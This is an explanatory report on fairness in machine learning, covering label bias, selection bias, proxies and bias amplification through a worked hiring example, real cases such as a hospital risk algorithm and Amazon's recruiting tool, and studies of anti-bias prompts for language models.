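# Specifying fairness in learned systems trained on biased data

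## How a classifier learns from labels, and how labels can be biased

Fairness in machine learning is the study of how to stop automated decisions from disadvantaging people because of race, sex, age, disability or another characteristic on which the decisions should not improperly depend. Researchers call these characteristics protected attributes. Automated decisions about people are now routine. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (Liu, Raji and colleagues, 2025) lists risk scores for judges, sepsis alarms in hospitals, tools that flag students likely to drop out, an Austrian system for profiling jobseekers, and software for hiring and lending. More than 60% of the US population lives in a jurisdiction that uses risk scores in decisions about release before trial.

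When a learned system discriminates, the cause is usually its training data rather than its developers' intent. The system learns patterns in past outcomes, and if people discriminated when they produced those outcomes, discrimination is one of the patterns. Language models, the systems behind chatbots, raise a version of the same problem because they learn from human writing and human ratings.

### Learning from labels

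A classifier is a rule that uses what an organisation knows about a case to guess something it does not know. A lender, for example, holds facts about each past borrower, such as income and credit history, and a record of whether the borrower repaid. The facts are the features, X. The record is the label, Y, which equals 1 for a positive outcome ("repaid") and 0 for a negative one. The classifier is a function f that turns features into a guess, Ŷ = f(X). In this report, "positive" always means favourable, but some of the credit literature calls default the "positive" outcome, which swaps the meaning of several terms below.

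To choose among the many possible functions, one needs a way to score them. A loss function ℓ(ŷ, y) puts a cost on guessing ŷ when the label is y. In the simplest version a wrong guess costs 1 and a right guess costs 0. Ideally the lender would pick the f with the lowest expected loss over everyone who might ever apply, but nobody has data on everyone who might ever apply. What the lender has is n past examples, so it computes the average over those:

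average loss of f = (1/n) × [ ℓ(f(x₁), y₁) + ℓ(f(x₂), y₂) + … + ℓ(f(xₙ), yₙ) ]

With the 0-or-1 loss, the average loss is the share of past cases in which the guess and the label disagree. Training means searching a set of allowed functions for the one with the lowest average loss. The technical name for this is empirical risk minimisation, as in the title of *Empirical Risk Minimization Under Fairness Constraints* (Donini, Oneto and colleagues, 2018), and a plainer name is error minimisation. The raw count of mistakes is awkward to minimise, so most algorithms minimise a smoother quantity instead.

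Let p be the fraction of people with features x who have a positive label, P(Y = 1 | X = x). Guessing 1 for all of them is wrong with probability 1 − p, and guessing 0 is wrong with probability p. The classifier with the fewest errors therefore guesses 1 when p is above one half and 0 otherwise, and doing better would require more features. The cut-off changes when one kind of error is worse than the other. The textbook chapter *Classification* gives the example of a lender that loses six times as much on a bad loan as it earns on a good one. If p is the fraction of loans repaid, that lender should approve only when p × 1 exceeds (1 − p) × 6, which means p above 6/7, or about 86%.

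The number p is a score, and the cut-off is a threshold. In most real systems, a model estimates a score for each person, and somebody sets a threshold that turns scores into decisions. A person's ideal score is the fraction of people with the same combination of features who have positive labels.

The best possible classifier here is the one that best predicts Y, the entry in the records. If the entries are systematically wrong, that classifier predicts the wrong entries most accurately, and collecting more data of the same kind only brings the trained model closer to it. Developers normally check a model by testing it on data held out from training, but this does not help because the held-out labels come from the same source.

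*Ground(less) Truth* (Guerdan, Wu and colleagues, 2023) splits the building of a predictive model into two steps, measurement and prediction. Developers first choose a recorded quantity to stand for the thing they care about, then fit a model to that quantity. Held-out data can test the prediction step but not the measurement step, because nobody has observed the real target for the held-out people either.

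### Three ways for the data to mislead

Y* denotes the true value the decision is supposed to be based on, and Y still denotes the recorded label. Y can differ from Y* in several ways, and the right correction depends on which one applies.

Label bias means that labels are wrong more often, or in a particular direction, for one group. Suppose a school trains essay-marking software on essays that teachers have already marked. If some of those teachers marked down phrasing typical of one group of children, then good essays by those children have low marks, and the software is trained to match those marks. *Introduction*, the opening chapter of the same textbook, takes this example from a real programming competition on automated essay scoring. *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (2025) describes a medical school that trained a program to sort applications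 using its admission files from earlier years. Those earlier selections had apparently been biased against women and people with an immigrant background, and the program discriminated against both.

Researchers usually model label bias as random flips. Blum and Stangl (2019), in *Recovering from Biased Data*, give every person a true label and then flip each positive label in the disadvantaged group to negative with a fixed probability ν, which others call the flip factor. *ProbLog4Fairness* (2025) includes a loan example that separates this one-sided flipping from ordinary random mistakes in the labels. Clerical errors that affect every group equally make a model worse but not biased in this sense. Real prejudice is presumably less uniform than the random-flip model. A manager might accept the obviously excellent candidates from a disliked group but judge the borderline ones harshly, so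 the errors would depend on the features as well as the group.

Selection bias means that people or outcomes from one group are missing from the data more often than those from another. Boston's Street Bump app used the sensors in residents' phones to detect potholes. Even if every report was accurate, the map would undercount potholes in poorer districts and in areas with many elderly people, because fewer people there owned smartphones.

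Sometimes the person is in the data and only the outcome is missing. A bank learns whether an applicant repays only if it lends the money, and a court learns whether a defendant reoffends before trial only if the judge releases the defendant. These are called selective labels. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) warns that training only on the accepted people can mean optimising the wrong objective. *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) proves that naive ways of handling the missing outcomes do not guarantee fairness over time. The problem is worst when past decision-makers treated groups differently, because the group they refused most often has the fewest known outcomes.

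Target mismatch differs from other kinds of label bias because the label may be accurate but measure something other than what the decision is about. For example, a company that wants good employees might train on past sales. Even correct sales figures can miss the value of someone who trained all the newcomers or was given the worst territory. *Measurement and Fairness* (Jacobs and Wallach, 2019) makes the general point that qualities like teacher effectiveness or risk of reoffending cannot be observed directly. They have to be inferred from something observable, and the assumptions behind that inference can fail.

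The bias a label introduces can be large. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined a commercial algorithm that US health systems used to pick patients with complex health needs for extra care. The label was medical cost, which insurance claims record well, but less money is spent on Black patients than on equally sick White patients. Among patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, the difference was $1,801 a year. At the score that triggered automatic enrolment, Black patients had 4.8 chronic conditions on average and White patients had 3.8. The researchers then trained new models that differed only in their label. Black patients made up 14.1% of the highest-risk group when the label was total cost, and 26.7% when it was the number of chronic conditions that flared up that year.

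Guerdan and colleagues borrow a thought experiment from earlier work on child welfare, in which an oracle predicts the label with perfect accuracy. Any concern that remains is a problem with the label, and improving the model won't fix it. To narrow down the problem, we can also imagine a careful clerk who rechecks every file against the facts. The clerk would correct the essay marks but would have no files to recheck for the potholes. In the hospital data, the clerk would find every cost correct and change nothing.

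The categories overlap. Employers often use performance reviews as the label for job performance, but reviews are an imperfect measure of it (target mismatch) and also reflect whatever prejudices the managers had (label bias). Guerdan and colleagues group both problems under "outcome measurement error" and list selective labels separately from selection bias. They also note that a decision can change the outcome that a model predicted, which the three categories don't cover. For example, a pupil predicted to fail may pass because the school responded to the prediction with extra tutoring.

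To test which kind of bias does the most harm, Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues (2025), in *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies*, added bias to good data. They took seven datasets, five of them tables about people and two of them collections of medical images, and changed only the training portion of each. In some runs they removed members of the disadvantaged group, up to all of them. In others they flipped some or all of that group's positive labels to negative. They also varied the strength of proxies, which are permitted features that carry information about a protected attribute, as a first name does about sex. Removing people did less harm than the field had assumed, and far less than flipped labels combined with strong proxies.

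That result is reassuring about only one kind of selection bias. Ceccon and colleagues removed some members of the disadvantaged group regardless of whether their outcomes were good or bad. Blum and Stangl study a worse kind, in which the group's positive cases go missing and its negative cases stay, so the group looks worse in the data than it really is. Such selective record-keeping resembles label bias much more than it resembles a small sample.

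### What "fair" can mean

Researchers have proposed dozens of formal definitions of fairness, and specialists in educational testing were already discussing similar ones in the 1960s and 1970s. Four of them are used most often. G denotes the group a person belongs to, which is either A or B.

Demographic parity holds when both groups receive favourable decisions at the same rate:

P(Ŷ = 1 | G = A) = P(Ŷ = 1 | G = B)

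Equal opportunity holds when people with a positive label receive favourable decisions at the same rate in both groups. In the lender's case, borrowers who would repay have the same chance of a loan whichever group they belong to:

P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1, G = A) = P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1, G = B)

Each side of that equation is a true positive rate. The corresponding figure for people with a negative label, P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 0), is the false positive rate. Equalised odds holds when both rates match across the groups:

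P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = y, G = A) = P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = y, G = B), for y = 1 and for y = 0

*Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016) introduced equal opportunity and equalised odds as alternatives to demographic parity. A classifier that predicts every label correctly always meets both.

Calibration concerns the score R, before anyone applies a threshold. It holds when a given score goes with the same frequency of positive labels in every group:

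P(Y = 1 | R = r, G = A) = P(Y = 1 | R = r, G = B), for every score r

A stricter version also requires the frequency to equal the score, so that in each group, 70% of the people who score 0.7 have a positive label.

With two groups, two possible labels and two possible decisions, there are only eight kinds of person to count, and anyone who has the eight totals can check the first three criteria without knowing how the model works. Calibration also needs the scores. But equal opportunity, equalised odds and calibration all use Y, the recorded label, including any errors or bias in it. Obermeyer and colleagues, for example, found that the hospital algorithm was well calibrated for cost but far from calibrated for illness. At the median score, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 and White patients $4,995. Demographic parity doesn't use Y, so it avoids this particular problem.

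A decision about an individual is counterfactually fair if it would have been the same had that person belonged to the other group, with everything that group membership causes changed accordingly. Checking this requires a causal model of how the person's features came about. Some scholars doubt that this comparison always makes sense, because it is unclear what it means to imagine the same person with a different race.

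One can intervene at three points to make a classifier meet one of these criteria. Before training, one can reweight the examples or transform the features. During training, one can limit or penalize some difference between groups while minimizing average loss. After training, one can adjust the decision threshold without changing the model. According to *Classification*, intervening during training can give the most useful classifier, because the optimization takes the criterion into account from the start, but it requires access to the raw data and the training code. Adjusting thresholds works on any model, even one bought from a vendor. The common objection is that it openly applies different cut-offs to different groups.

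### The hiring example

An invented set of job applicants makes all this concrete. It follows the model of Blum and Stangl, with round numbers.

An employer has files on 2,000 past applicants, 1,500 from group A and 500 from group B. All of them took a test, and half of each group passed. In both groups, 80% of those who passed are suitable for the job, as are 20% of those who failed. Half of each group is therefore suitable, which is 750 applicants from A and 250 from B.

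The correct rule is "accept those who pass", because most applicants who pass are suitable, most who fail are not, and the employer has no other evidence. The rule makes mistakes on 400 of the 2,000 applicants, and no rule based on the test and the group can make fewer. Judged against true suitability, it also satisfies every statistical criterion above. It accepts half of each group, including 80% of the suitable applicants (600 of 750 in A and 200 of 250 in B) and 20% of the unsuitable ones. A score of 0.8 for passing and 0.2 for failing is calibrated in both groups.

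The files, however, do not contain true suitability. They contain the verdicts of past managers. The managers judged group A correctly. In group B they recorded half of the suitable applicants as unsuitable, at random, whether or not the applicant had passed the test. This is label bias with ν = 1/2, and it produces the following records:

| Applicants | Number | Truly suitable | Recorded as suitable | Recorded as unsuitable |
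|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, passed | 750 | 600 | 600 | 150 |
| A, failed | 750 | 150 | 150 | 600 |
| B, passed | 250 | 200 | 100 | 150 |
| B, failed | 250 | 50 | 25 | 225 |

The employer sees every column except "truly suitable", and a model trained on the files has only the last two columns to match.

Selection bias would have produced different counts. If the managers had lost the files of half of B's suitable applicants instead of misjudging them, the data would have 100 suitable and 50 unsuitable applicants among B's passers, and 25 suitable and 200 unsuitable among its failers. The positive counts are the same as in the table, but label bias also moves the missing people into the negative column, where they count as evidence against the rest of their group.

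The example makes two assumptions that simplify the problem. The first is that both groups have the same share of suitable people. Blum and Stangl also assume this and concede that it may not hold everywhere, but they point to cases where it seems to, such as offences that different groups commit at similar rates but for which police arrest them at very different rates. The second is that the same rule is right for both groups. An employer who knew this could train on group A alone and would not have to worry about the managers. Blum and Stangl therefore let the best rule differ between groups, so finding the rule for group B requires B's own records.

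The employer in the example does not know it either. The files would look the same if the managers had judged everyone perfectly and B's applicants really were suitable only 40% of the time when they passed and 10% when they failed.

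## How minimising prediction error reproduces discrimination

A learning algorithm trained on the employer's files has to classify four kinds of applicant, those who passed and those who failed in each of groups A and B. For each kind, it either accepts everyone or rejects everyone, whichever disagrees with fewer of the recorded decisions.

### Counting the errors

In group A, minimising prediction error produces the correct rule, which is to accept those who passed and reject those who failed. Of the 750 people who passed, 600 have the label "suitable", so accepting them all contradicts 150 labels, while rejecting them all would contradict 600. Of the 750 who failed, 600 have the label "unsuitable", so rejecting them all contradicts another 150 labels, for a total of 300 errors in A.

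The algorithm rejects group B's failers, because rejecting them contradicts 25 labels and accepting them would contradict 225. Of B's passers, only 100 have a positive label and 150 have a negative one, so accepting them produces 150 errors and rejecting them produces 100. Including the 25 errors from rejecting the failers, accepting B's passers gives 175 errors on B's labels and rejecting everyone in B gives 125. The algorithm therefore rejects everyone in B, whatever their test result.

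Measured against the labels, the learned rule makes 425 errors across all 2,000 applicants (21.25%) and the correct rule makes 475 (23.75%). Measured against true suitability, the learned rule does worse, with 550 errors (27.5%) to the correct rule's 400 (20%). The difference of 150 comes entirely from B's passers, among whom the learned rule rejects 200 suitable people along with 50 unsuitable ones.

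A small change in how often the managers misjudged B's suitable applicants would have made a large difference to the outcome. Of B's passers, 80% are actually suitable, so if the managers misjudge a fraction ν of those, the share of passers with a positive label is 0.8 × (1 − ν), which falls below one half when ν exceeds 3/8. If ν were 35%, 52% of the passers would still have positive labels, and the model would treat the two groups identically despite its biased data. At 40%, the share is 48%, and the model rejects all of B's passers. Blum and Stangl describe the same jump more generally, with error minimisation rejecting all the people whom the correct rule would accept once most of them have negative labels. A real model deals with many features and many kinds of applicant, so it would probably reject B's applicants a few at a time as ν rose, starting with the borderline ones.

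Missing files are less dangerous than misjudged ones. If the managers had instead lost the files of half of B's suitable applicants, most of B's remaining passers would still have positive labels, and the algorithm would accept them. The managers would have to lose more than three quarters of the suitable applicants' files before negative labels outnumbered positive ones.

### Testing on held-out data

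A cautious employer might compare the two rules on 2,000 new files. If the same managers judged the new applicants, the new labels have the same bias. Apart from chance variation, the rule that rejects all of B will again have an error rate of 21.25%, and the correct rule 23.75%. The test favours the discriminatory rule by 2.5 percentage points, although that rule is actually 7.5 points worse.

Splitting the results by group doesn't help either. Measured against B's labels alone, rejecting everyone is wrong 25% of the time and the correct rule 35%, so the correct rule looks worst for the people it would treat fairly.

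The employer would surely notice that the model accepts nobody from B, but might think this fair because the managers recorded only 25% of B's applicants as suitable, compared with 50% of A's. To detect the fault, the employer needs evidence that did not come from the managers. It could hire some applicants from B who passed, regardless of the managers' verdicts, and see how they do, or have someone else judge a random sample of the applicants the managers judged.

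### Removing the protected attribute

The obvious remedy is to delete the group column, so that the model cannot treat the groups differently. Researchers call this fairness through unawareness.

Leaving the algorithm only the test result works in this example. Of the 1,000 passers, 700 have positive labels, and of the 1,000 failers, 175 do. The algorithm therefore accepts the passers and rejects the failers, which is the correct rule. The managers' bias is still in the labels, but A's accurate labels outweigh it. This depends on the same rule being right for both groups, and on B being a minority. If B made up more than three quarters of the passers, most passers would have negative labels and the model would reject everyone.

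Now suppose the files also record membership of a club, to which 80% of B and 4% of A belong. Within each group, membership is unrelated to the test result or to suitability. An employer looking for good workers would have no reason to consider membership.

The club has 230 members who passed the test, 200 from B and 30 from A. The 200 from B have 80 positive labels and 120 negative ones, and the 30 from A have 24 positive and 6 negative. Together they have 104 positive labels and 126 negative ones, so the algorithm rejects all 230. It also rejects the members who failed. It accepts the applicants outside the club who passed, because nearly all of them are from A. It therefore accepts 50 of B's 500 applicants (10%) and 720 of A's 1,500 (48%).

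| Rule | Accepts from A | Accepts from B | Error on recorded labels | Error on true suitability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accept all passers (correct rule) | 50% | 50% | 23.75% | 20% |
| Accept only A's passers (learned with the group column) | 50% | 0% | 21.25% | 27.5% |
| Accept only passers outside the club (learned without the group column) | 48% | 10% | 22.65% | 26.9% |

The managers' verdicts still depend on group membership after the column is deleted, so the algorithm lowers its error by using any other feature that reveals the group. This also disadvantages the 30 passers from A who belong to the club.

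A proxy has to be fairly strong to have this effect. In the example, the algorithm rejects passing members only if more than three quarters of them come from B. If 10% of A belonged to the club instead of 4%, the passing members would have 140 positive labels and 135 negative ones, and the model would accept them. But files usually contain many features, and several weak proxies can combine into a strong one. Suppose there were two clubs of this weaker kind, and that within each group, belonging to one was independent of belonging to the other. Neither club would do any harm alone, but 320 people from B and only 15 from A would belong to both. A model that could combine the two columns would reject all of them, and B's acceptance rate would fall from 50% to 18%.

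Jiang and Nachum (2019), in *Identifying and Correcting Label Bias in Machine Learning*, call such overlaps redundant encodings and, citing work from 2008, conclude that ignoring the protected features is largely ineffective. Sometimes there is no separate column to delete. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recounts a 2019 study of software for detecting toxic posts. Annotators had labelled tweets in African-American English as toxic far more often than equivalent tweets in standard English, and models trained on those labels moderated Black users' speech accordingly. The dialect is in the words the model has to read, and language models can infer a person's group from similar cues.

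Leaving out the attribute can be enough when the remaining features reveal little about it. *Mitigating Algorithmic Bias in Cancer Site Classification Models* (2026) examined this in a model that uses pathology reports to identify where in the body a cancer is. The researchers trained a second model to predict race from the reports and found that the two models relied on mostly different features. When they removed the few features that overlapped, the accuracy score for White, Black and Asian patients changed by at most 1.1 percentage points. Results for smaller groups varied more, but those groups had too few patients to support firm conclusions.

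In other cases, removing race from a model's inputs does harm. *Race adjustments in clinical algorithms can help correct for racial disparities* (2024) compared two versions of a medical risk score, one with race among its inputs and one without. The version without race underestimated the risk of Black participants. Black participants made up 66.1% of the half ranked as higher-risk by this version, compared with 74.4% for the version that included race. One cause was that family history was underreported to different degrees in different racial groups. If the records of one group often omit a relative's illness, a blank entry is weaker evidence that no relative was ill, and a model can only learn this if its inputs identify each person's group.

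In the hiring example, the managers' bias was in the labels, and the group column helped the model reproduce it. In the risk score, a feature was less reliable for one group, and the column helped the model correct for that. A developer therefore needs some idea of which part of the data is wrong before deleting the column.

*Fairness Constraints* (Zafar, Valera and colleagues, 2015) proposes a compromise in which training uses the protected attribute to measure and limit how strongly decisions correlate with it, but the finished classifier does not need it to make decisions. An organisation that never records the attribute cannot use this method, and would also struggle to find out whether its model discriminates.

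### Bias amplification

In the hiring files, 50% of group A and 25% of group B have positive labels, a gap of 25 percentage points. The model given the group column accepts 50% of A and none of B, a gap of 50 points. The model given only the club has a gap of 38 points. Both gaps are wider than the one in the training data, an effect researchers call bias amplification.

Here the threshold makes the gap in decisions larger than the gap in the labels. A passer from B has a 40% chance of a positive label, so a score of 0.4 is accurate, but the threshold turns that score into a rejection for every one of them. If the employer instead accepted a random 40% of B's passers and 10% of its failers, B's acceptance rate would be 25%, as in the records. *Feature-Wise Bias Amplification* (2018) shows that even the best possible classifier can predict one label nearly always when the features separate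 the two labels poorly and one label is only slightly more common than the other. A threshold can also shrink the gap. If the managers had misjudged 35% of B's suitable applicants, the labels would have a gap of 17.5 points and the decisions would have none.

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2017), in *Men Also Like Shopping*, found amplification in image recognition. One of their two tasks used imSitu, a collection of photographs labelled with an activity and who is doing it. For each of 212 activities, they compared the share of men among the men and women shown doing it in the training labels with the share in a trained model's predictions for new photographs. Men made up 33% of the people cooking in the training set but 16% in the predictions. For tuning something, the share of men rose from 87.8% to 100%.

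The average shift towards the gender that already dominated was 5.0 percentage points, rising to 7.2 points for activities in which one gender made up at least 70% of the training examples. In the second task, recognising 66 kinds of object in the MS-COCO image collection, the average shift was 3.6 points. Amplification appeared for about 46% of the activities and 66% of the objects.

The model in these experiments predicted the activity and the person's gender jointly, so it could use one to guess the other. If a photograph shows someone at a stove and the face is hidden, guessing "woman" will be wrong least often. A model that makes this guess for every such photograph turns a two-to-one majority of women into a much larger majority in its predictions.

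These photographs came from the web and varied in many ways at once. In *A Systematic Study of Bias Amplification*, Hall, van der Maaten and colleagues (2022) used images in which they could control the bias. They randomly divided the categories in standard image collections into a positive and a negative class. They then created two artificial groups by inverting some of the images, which a neural network can tell from normal ones almost perfectly. They set how strongly group and class were correlated by choosing how many images to invert in each class. At one setting, they inverted 20% of the positive images and 80% of the negative ones.

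The networks amplified the bias at every level of correlation between group and class except zero, where there was no bias to amplify, and perfect correlation, where the bias could not grow. Very small networks amplified it most, presumably because they could learn only the easiest features, and inversion was the easiest of all. Amplification was lowest in medium-sized networks and rose again in larger ones. It was also much stronger early in training than later.

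To test whether the ease of recognising the group was responsible, Hall and colleagues swapped the roles, so that the network had to predict inversion and the object in the picture became the group. Early in training, the network dampened the bias instead of amplifying it. In a further experiment, they blended two pictures, one showing the class and one showing the group, and varied how visible each was. The networks dampened the bias when the group picture was faint and amplified it when the group picture was clearly more visible than the class picture. If the result carries over to data about people, models used in hiring could amplify bias, because a CV may well reveal someone's sex or background more clearly than how well they will do the job. However, the study covers only image classification with two classes and two artificial groups.

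*An Effective Theory of Bias Amplification* (Subramonian, Bell and colleagues, 2024) suggests other routes to amplification, but it uses the term in a different sense. It analyses ridge regression, a model simple enough to work out mathematically, and compares the gap in test error between two groups when one model serves both with the gap when each group has its own model. The shared model amplifies bias if its gap is larger. By this measure, amplification can happen even when the groups are equally large and the data contain no misleading correlations. Stopping training early or tuning the penalty on large weights can reduce it.

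*BRIDGE the Gap* (2026) studies the automated scoring of work by students who are still learning English. When these students make up a small part of the training data, errors in scoring their work add little to the average loss, so correcting those errors barely lowers it. The paper divides bias amplification into two kinds of mistake: undeserved high scores, which go more often to other students, and undeserved low scores, which go more often to English learners. *Language Models Embody and Amplify Human Cognitive Distortions* (2026) argues that studies typically find stronger biases in language models' output than in the training data or the people who wrote it, and that cleaner data alone is therefore unlikely to be enough.

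Removing the amplification still leaves the original bias. Zhao and colleagues adjusted their model's predictions to bring the gender ratios closer to those of the training set, which cut the average amplification by 40.5% in one task and 47.5% in the other. If the adjustment had worked perfectly, 33% of the people the model predicted to be cooking would have been men, as in the training set. The equivalent in the hiring example would be to accept 25% of B, when half of B is suitable.

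### Three real systems

The hospital algorithm that Obermeyer and colleagues examined did not use race as an input. It predicted costs from the previous year's insurance claims, which included age, sex, diagnoses, medications and past costs. Because of the gap in spending, an accurate prediction of cost ranks Black patients too low, and leaving out race does not correct this. The researchers had the algorithm's scores and the medical records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at one large academic hospital. They simulated a fairer ranking by replacing healthier White patients above the cut-off for automatic enrolment with sicker Black patients below it, until the two patients at the margin were equally ill. This raised the proportion of patients above the cut-off who were Black from 17.7% to 46.5%.

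A developer who checked the algorithm in the usual way would have been satisfied with it. When the researchers trained their own models, the 3% of patients ranked highest by the cost model accounted for 16.5% of all costs, while the top 3% from a model trained to predict flare-ups of chronic illness accounted for 12.1%. A developer comparing the two on how well they predicted cost would therefore have chosen the cost model, even though it was more biased.

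Human review corrected little of this. The algorithm automatically enrolled only patients with the top 3% of scores, and doctors considered the others in the top 45% for the programme. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black. Picking patients at random among those with similar scores would have given 18.3%, and picking those with the worst predicted health would have given 26.9%. *Language Models Embody and Amplify Human Cognitive Distortions* describes similar deference in hiring experiments, where people working with a moderately biased language model copied its racial preferences almost exactly.

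The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million of its own patients and confirmed the result. At equal risk scores, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients. The manufacturer and the researchers then tried a new label that combined predicted health with predicted cost, without changing the inputs or the training process. The excess fell by 84%, to 7,758, which is good evidence that the label was the main cause. The remedy worked because the hospital's records contained a better measure of illness, whereas the employer in the hiring example has no alternative set of verdicts to use.

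Amazon's recruiting tool is the best-known case in hiring, although the evidence is thinner. *Amazon scraps secret AI recruiting tool that showed bias against women* (Dastin, 2018) is a Reuters report based on accounts from five people familiar with the project. A team in Edinburgh built 500 models for different jobs and locations, which learned to recognise some 50,000 terms from CVs sent to the company over ten years, mostly by men. By 2015 the company had realised that the tool's ratings for software and other technical jobs were not gender-neutral. The tool marked down CVs containing the word "women's", as in "women's chess club captain", and graduates of two all-women's colleges.

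Amazon edited the programs to make them neutral to those terms, but Dastin's sources said the models could still discriminate in other ways. The system also favoured verbs that were more common on male engineers' CVs, such as "executed" and "captured", which someone listing words to remove for fairness would probably not think to include. The company had disbanded the team by the start of 2017.

Dastin's report doesn't establish that the models learned from biased hiring decisions, though the case is usually cited as an example of this. A shortage of women among the applicants would not by itself cause a model that predicts who gets hired to penalise the word "women's". Either women were also hired at a lower rate, or the models were scoring how closely a CV resembled the typical past applicant's. Dastin does not say which label the models learned from. Amazon gave up on the tool partly because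 of bias, but also because it often recommended unqualified people and its results were almost random. Amazon said that the tool "was never used by Amazon recruiters to evaluate candidates". Dastin's sources said that recruiters looked at its recommendations but never relied on them alone.

In medical imaging, the image itself is a proxy for race. *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging* (2022) found that neural networks can accurately predict patients' self-reported race from scans alone, which human experts are not thought to be able to do. The researchers could not identify which image features made this possible, so there is no obvious feature to remove.

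Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*, asked whether models that diagnose disease use demographic information. They trained 3,456 models on one large collection of chest X-rays, varying the diagnosis, the training method and the settings, and ran smaller checks on images of skin and eyes. To measure how much a model had learned about patients' demographics, they froze the part that extracts features from the image and trained a new final stage to predict age, race or sex from those features. They also measured how much more often the model missed illness in one group than in another, and found differences of up to 30 percentage points between age groups.

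The models from which age, race or sex was easiest to recover tended to have the largest gaps. The correlation between ease of recovery and size of gap was 0.82 for age when the task was to classify an X-ray as free of any finding, and 0.71 for race when the task was to detect fluid around the lungs. Yang and colleagues take this as confirmation that the models use demographic shortcuts, meaning correlations that hold in the training data but have no clinical basis. Minimising error would encourage such shortcuts. If a disease is more common among the older patients in the training set, signs of age help to predict it, and the model becomes more likely to miss it in a young patient. Training methods that discourage shortcuts closed many of the gaps with little loss of accuracy on data from the same source, but the improvement did not reliably hold at other hospitals.

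*SHORTKIT-ML* (2026) confirmed that imaging models encode demographic information. It applied 13 detection methods to the models' internal representations and still found this information when it compared only patients with the same diagnosis. Agreement between the methods was moderate. About half of them detected race in one X-ray collection. Three of the 13 gave a positive result whatever the data. *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging* (2025) found that a more general model had larger gaps between demographic groups than board-certified radiologists did, and that it missed illness more often in female, younger and Black patients.

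It is less certain whether the information about race or age in the models causes those gaps. A model can contain information that it does not use for diagnosis, as Yang and colleagues acknowledge, so a correlation across thousands of models does not prove causation. *Encoding Versus Linear Use of Patient Characteristics in Chest X-Ray Foundation Models* (2026) points out that this step has been tested directly much less than the first, and that earlier audits did not separate a model's own faults from real clinical links between a disease and a patient's age, sex or race. A good diagnostic model should use some of those links, such as the much higher rate of breast cancer in women.

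## Telling a language model not to be biased

An employer who screens applicants with a language model usually cannot retrain it, but can add a sentence to the prompt (the text the model receives) asking it not to discriminate by race or gender. *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (Hoffstedde, Hirota and colleagues, 2026) notes that this practice is widespread because it requires no access to the model's internals.

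A language model breaks its prompt into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through many layers of arithmetic to produce a probability for each possible next token. Training has already fixed the parameters of that arithmetic, so an instruction not to be biased only adds to the input. Any association the parameters hold between a first name and a good employee remains. A classifier can discriminate through proxies even after its developers delete the group column, and an instruction to disregard a name does not even remove the name from the prompt.

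Instructions affect a model's answers because training also teaches models to do what a prompt asks. A model told not to be biased should ideally give the answer it would have given if the prompt had never mentioned race or gender, but the instruction doesn't contain that answer, so the model has to estimate it. People are bad at the same task. *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models* (Christian and Mazor, 2026) cites research on hindsight bias, in which people who know how something turned out misjudge what they would have expected beforehand. Telling them to overcome the bias does not remove it.

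### Early results

The first tests, in *The Capacity for Moral Self-Correction in Large Language Models* (Ganguli et al., 2023) and *Evaluating and Mitigating Discrimination in Language Model Decisions* (Tamkin et al., 2023), found that asking a model to avoid bias could reduce it. According to Christian and Mazor's summary of the two papers, prompting helped some models but was far from a complete solution, and it often made answers less sensitive to facts that should matter.

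Tamkin and colleagues used scenarios written by a language model, each ending in a yes-or-no question about a person, such as whether to award them a scholarship or give them priority for a kidney transplant. One part of their dataset combined 70 scenarios with three genders, five races and nine ages, for 9,450 prompts. They measured bias as the difference between a model's answers to the same scenario about different people. *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (Karvonen and Marks, 2025) reports that a plain request not to let demographic characteristics influence the decision worked well in these scenarios. Veldanda and colleagues (2023) had similar success with real CVs in which they changed only the names.

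Faults in the scenarios make the early numbers less certain. Christian and Mazor checked the scenarios and found two in which "yes" was bad for the person, including one about permanently suspending an account. Varying age mechanically had produced a retired schoolteacher aged 20 and an applicant with 100 years of experience. More seriously, the wording sometimes changed with the person's race. In a scenario about military recruitment, the text about a young Black woman said that "while young" she had great potential, but the text about a young white woman left out that phrase. A model that answered those two prompts differently might have been responding to the wording rather than to race.

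### Adding realistic detail

Karvonen and Marks tested whether anti-bias instructions would still work in a prompt more like one an employer would write. They took just over a hundred real CVs of IT workers and made versions of each with names and pronouns suggesting a Black or White man or woman. They then prompted the model to decide whether to interview each candidate. They measured bias as the difference in interview rates between groups with otherwise identical CVs.

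Every prompt contained one of four anti-bias instructions. The shortest stated that discrimination by gender, race or pregnancy is illegal. The second, taken from Tamkin and colleagues, warned of legal consequences and prohibited both favouring and penalising historically disadvantaged groups. The third told the model to look for hidden assumptions and unnecessary job requirements. The fourth set out principles of equal opportunity in several paragraphs.

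With only these instructions and a CV, the racial gap averaged less than 2 percentage points in each of four open-weight models (those whose parameters anyone can download). This matched the earlier findings. The researchers then added a company's name, a job location and a description of the company's culture from its public careers page. With Meta's description in the prompt, the gap in Mistral Small 24B rose from 2 points to nearly 12. Three commercial models, GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash, developed gaps of 6 to 9 points. All of these gaps favoured Black candidates over White ones. There were also gender gaps, which were generally smaller and favoured women.

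Under the legal reminder, for example, Mistral recommended interviewing 44% of the Black candidates and 30% of the White candidates, who had the same CVs.

No single wording worked best for both Mistral and Gemini, so an employer who chose a wording by testing it on one would have chosen badly for the other. The warning from Tamkin and colleagues left Mistral with a racial gap of 4 points, while the other three instructions left gaps of 13 to 15. The same warning left Gemini with a gap of 11 points, while the instruction about hidden assumptions, which had done worst with Mistral, left a gap of 5.

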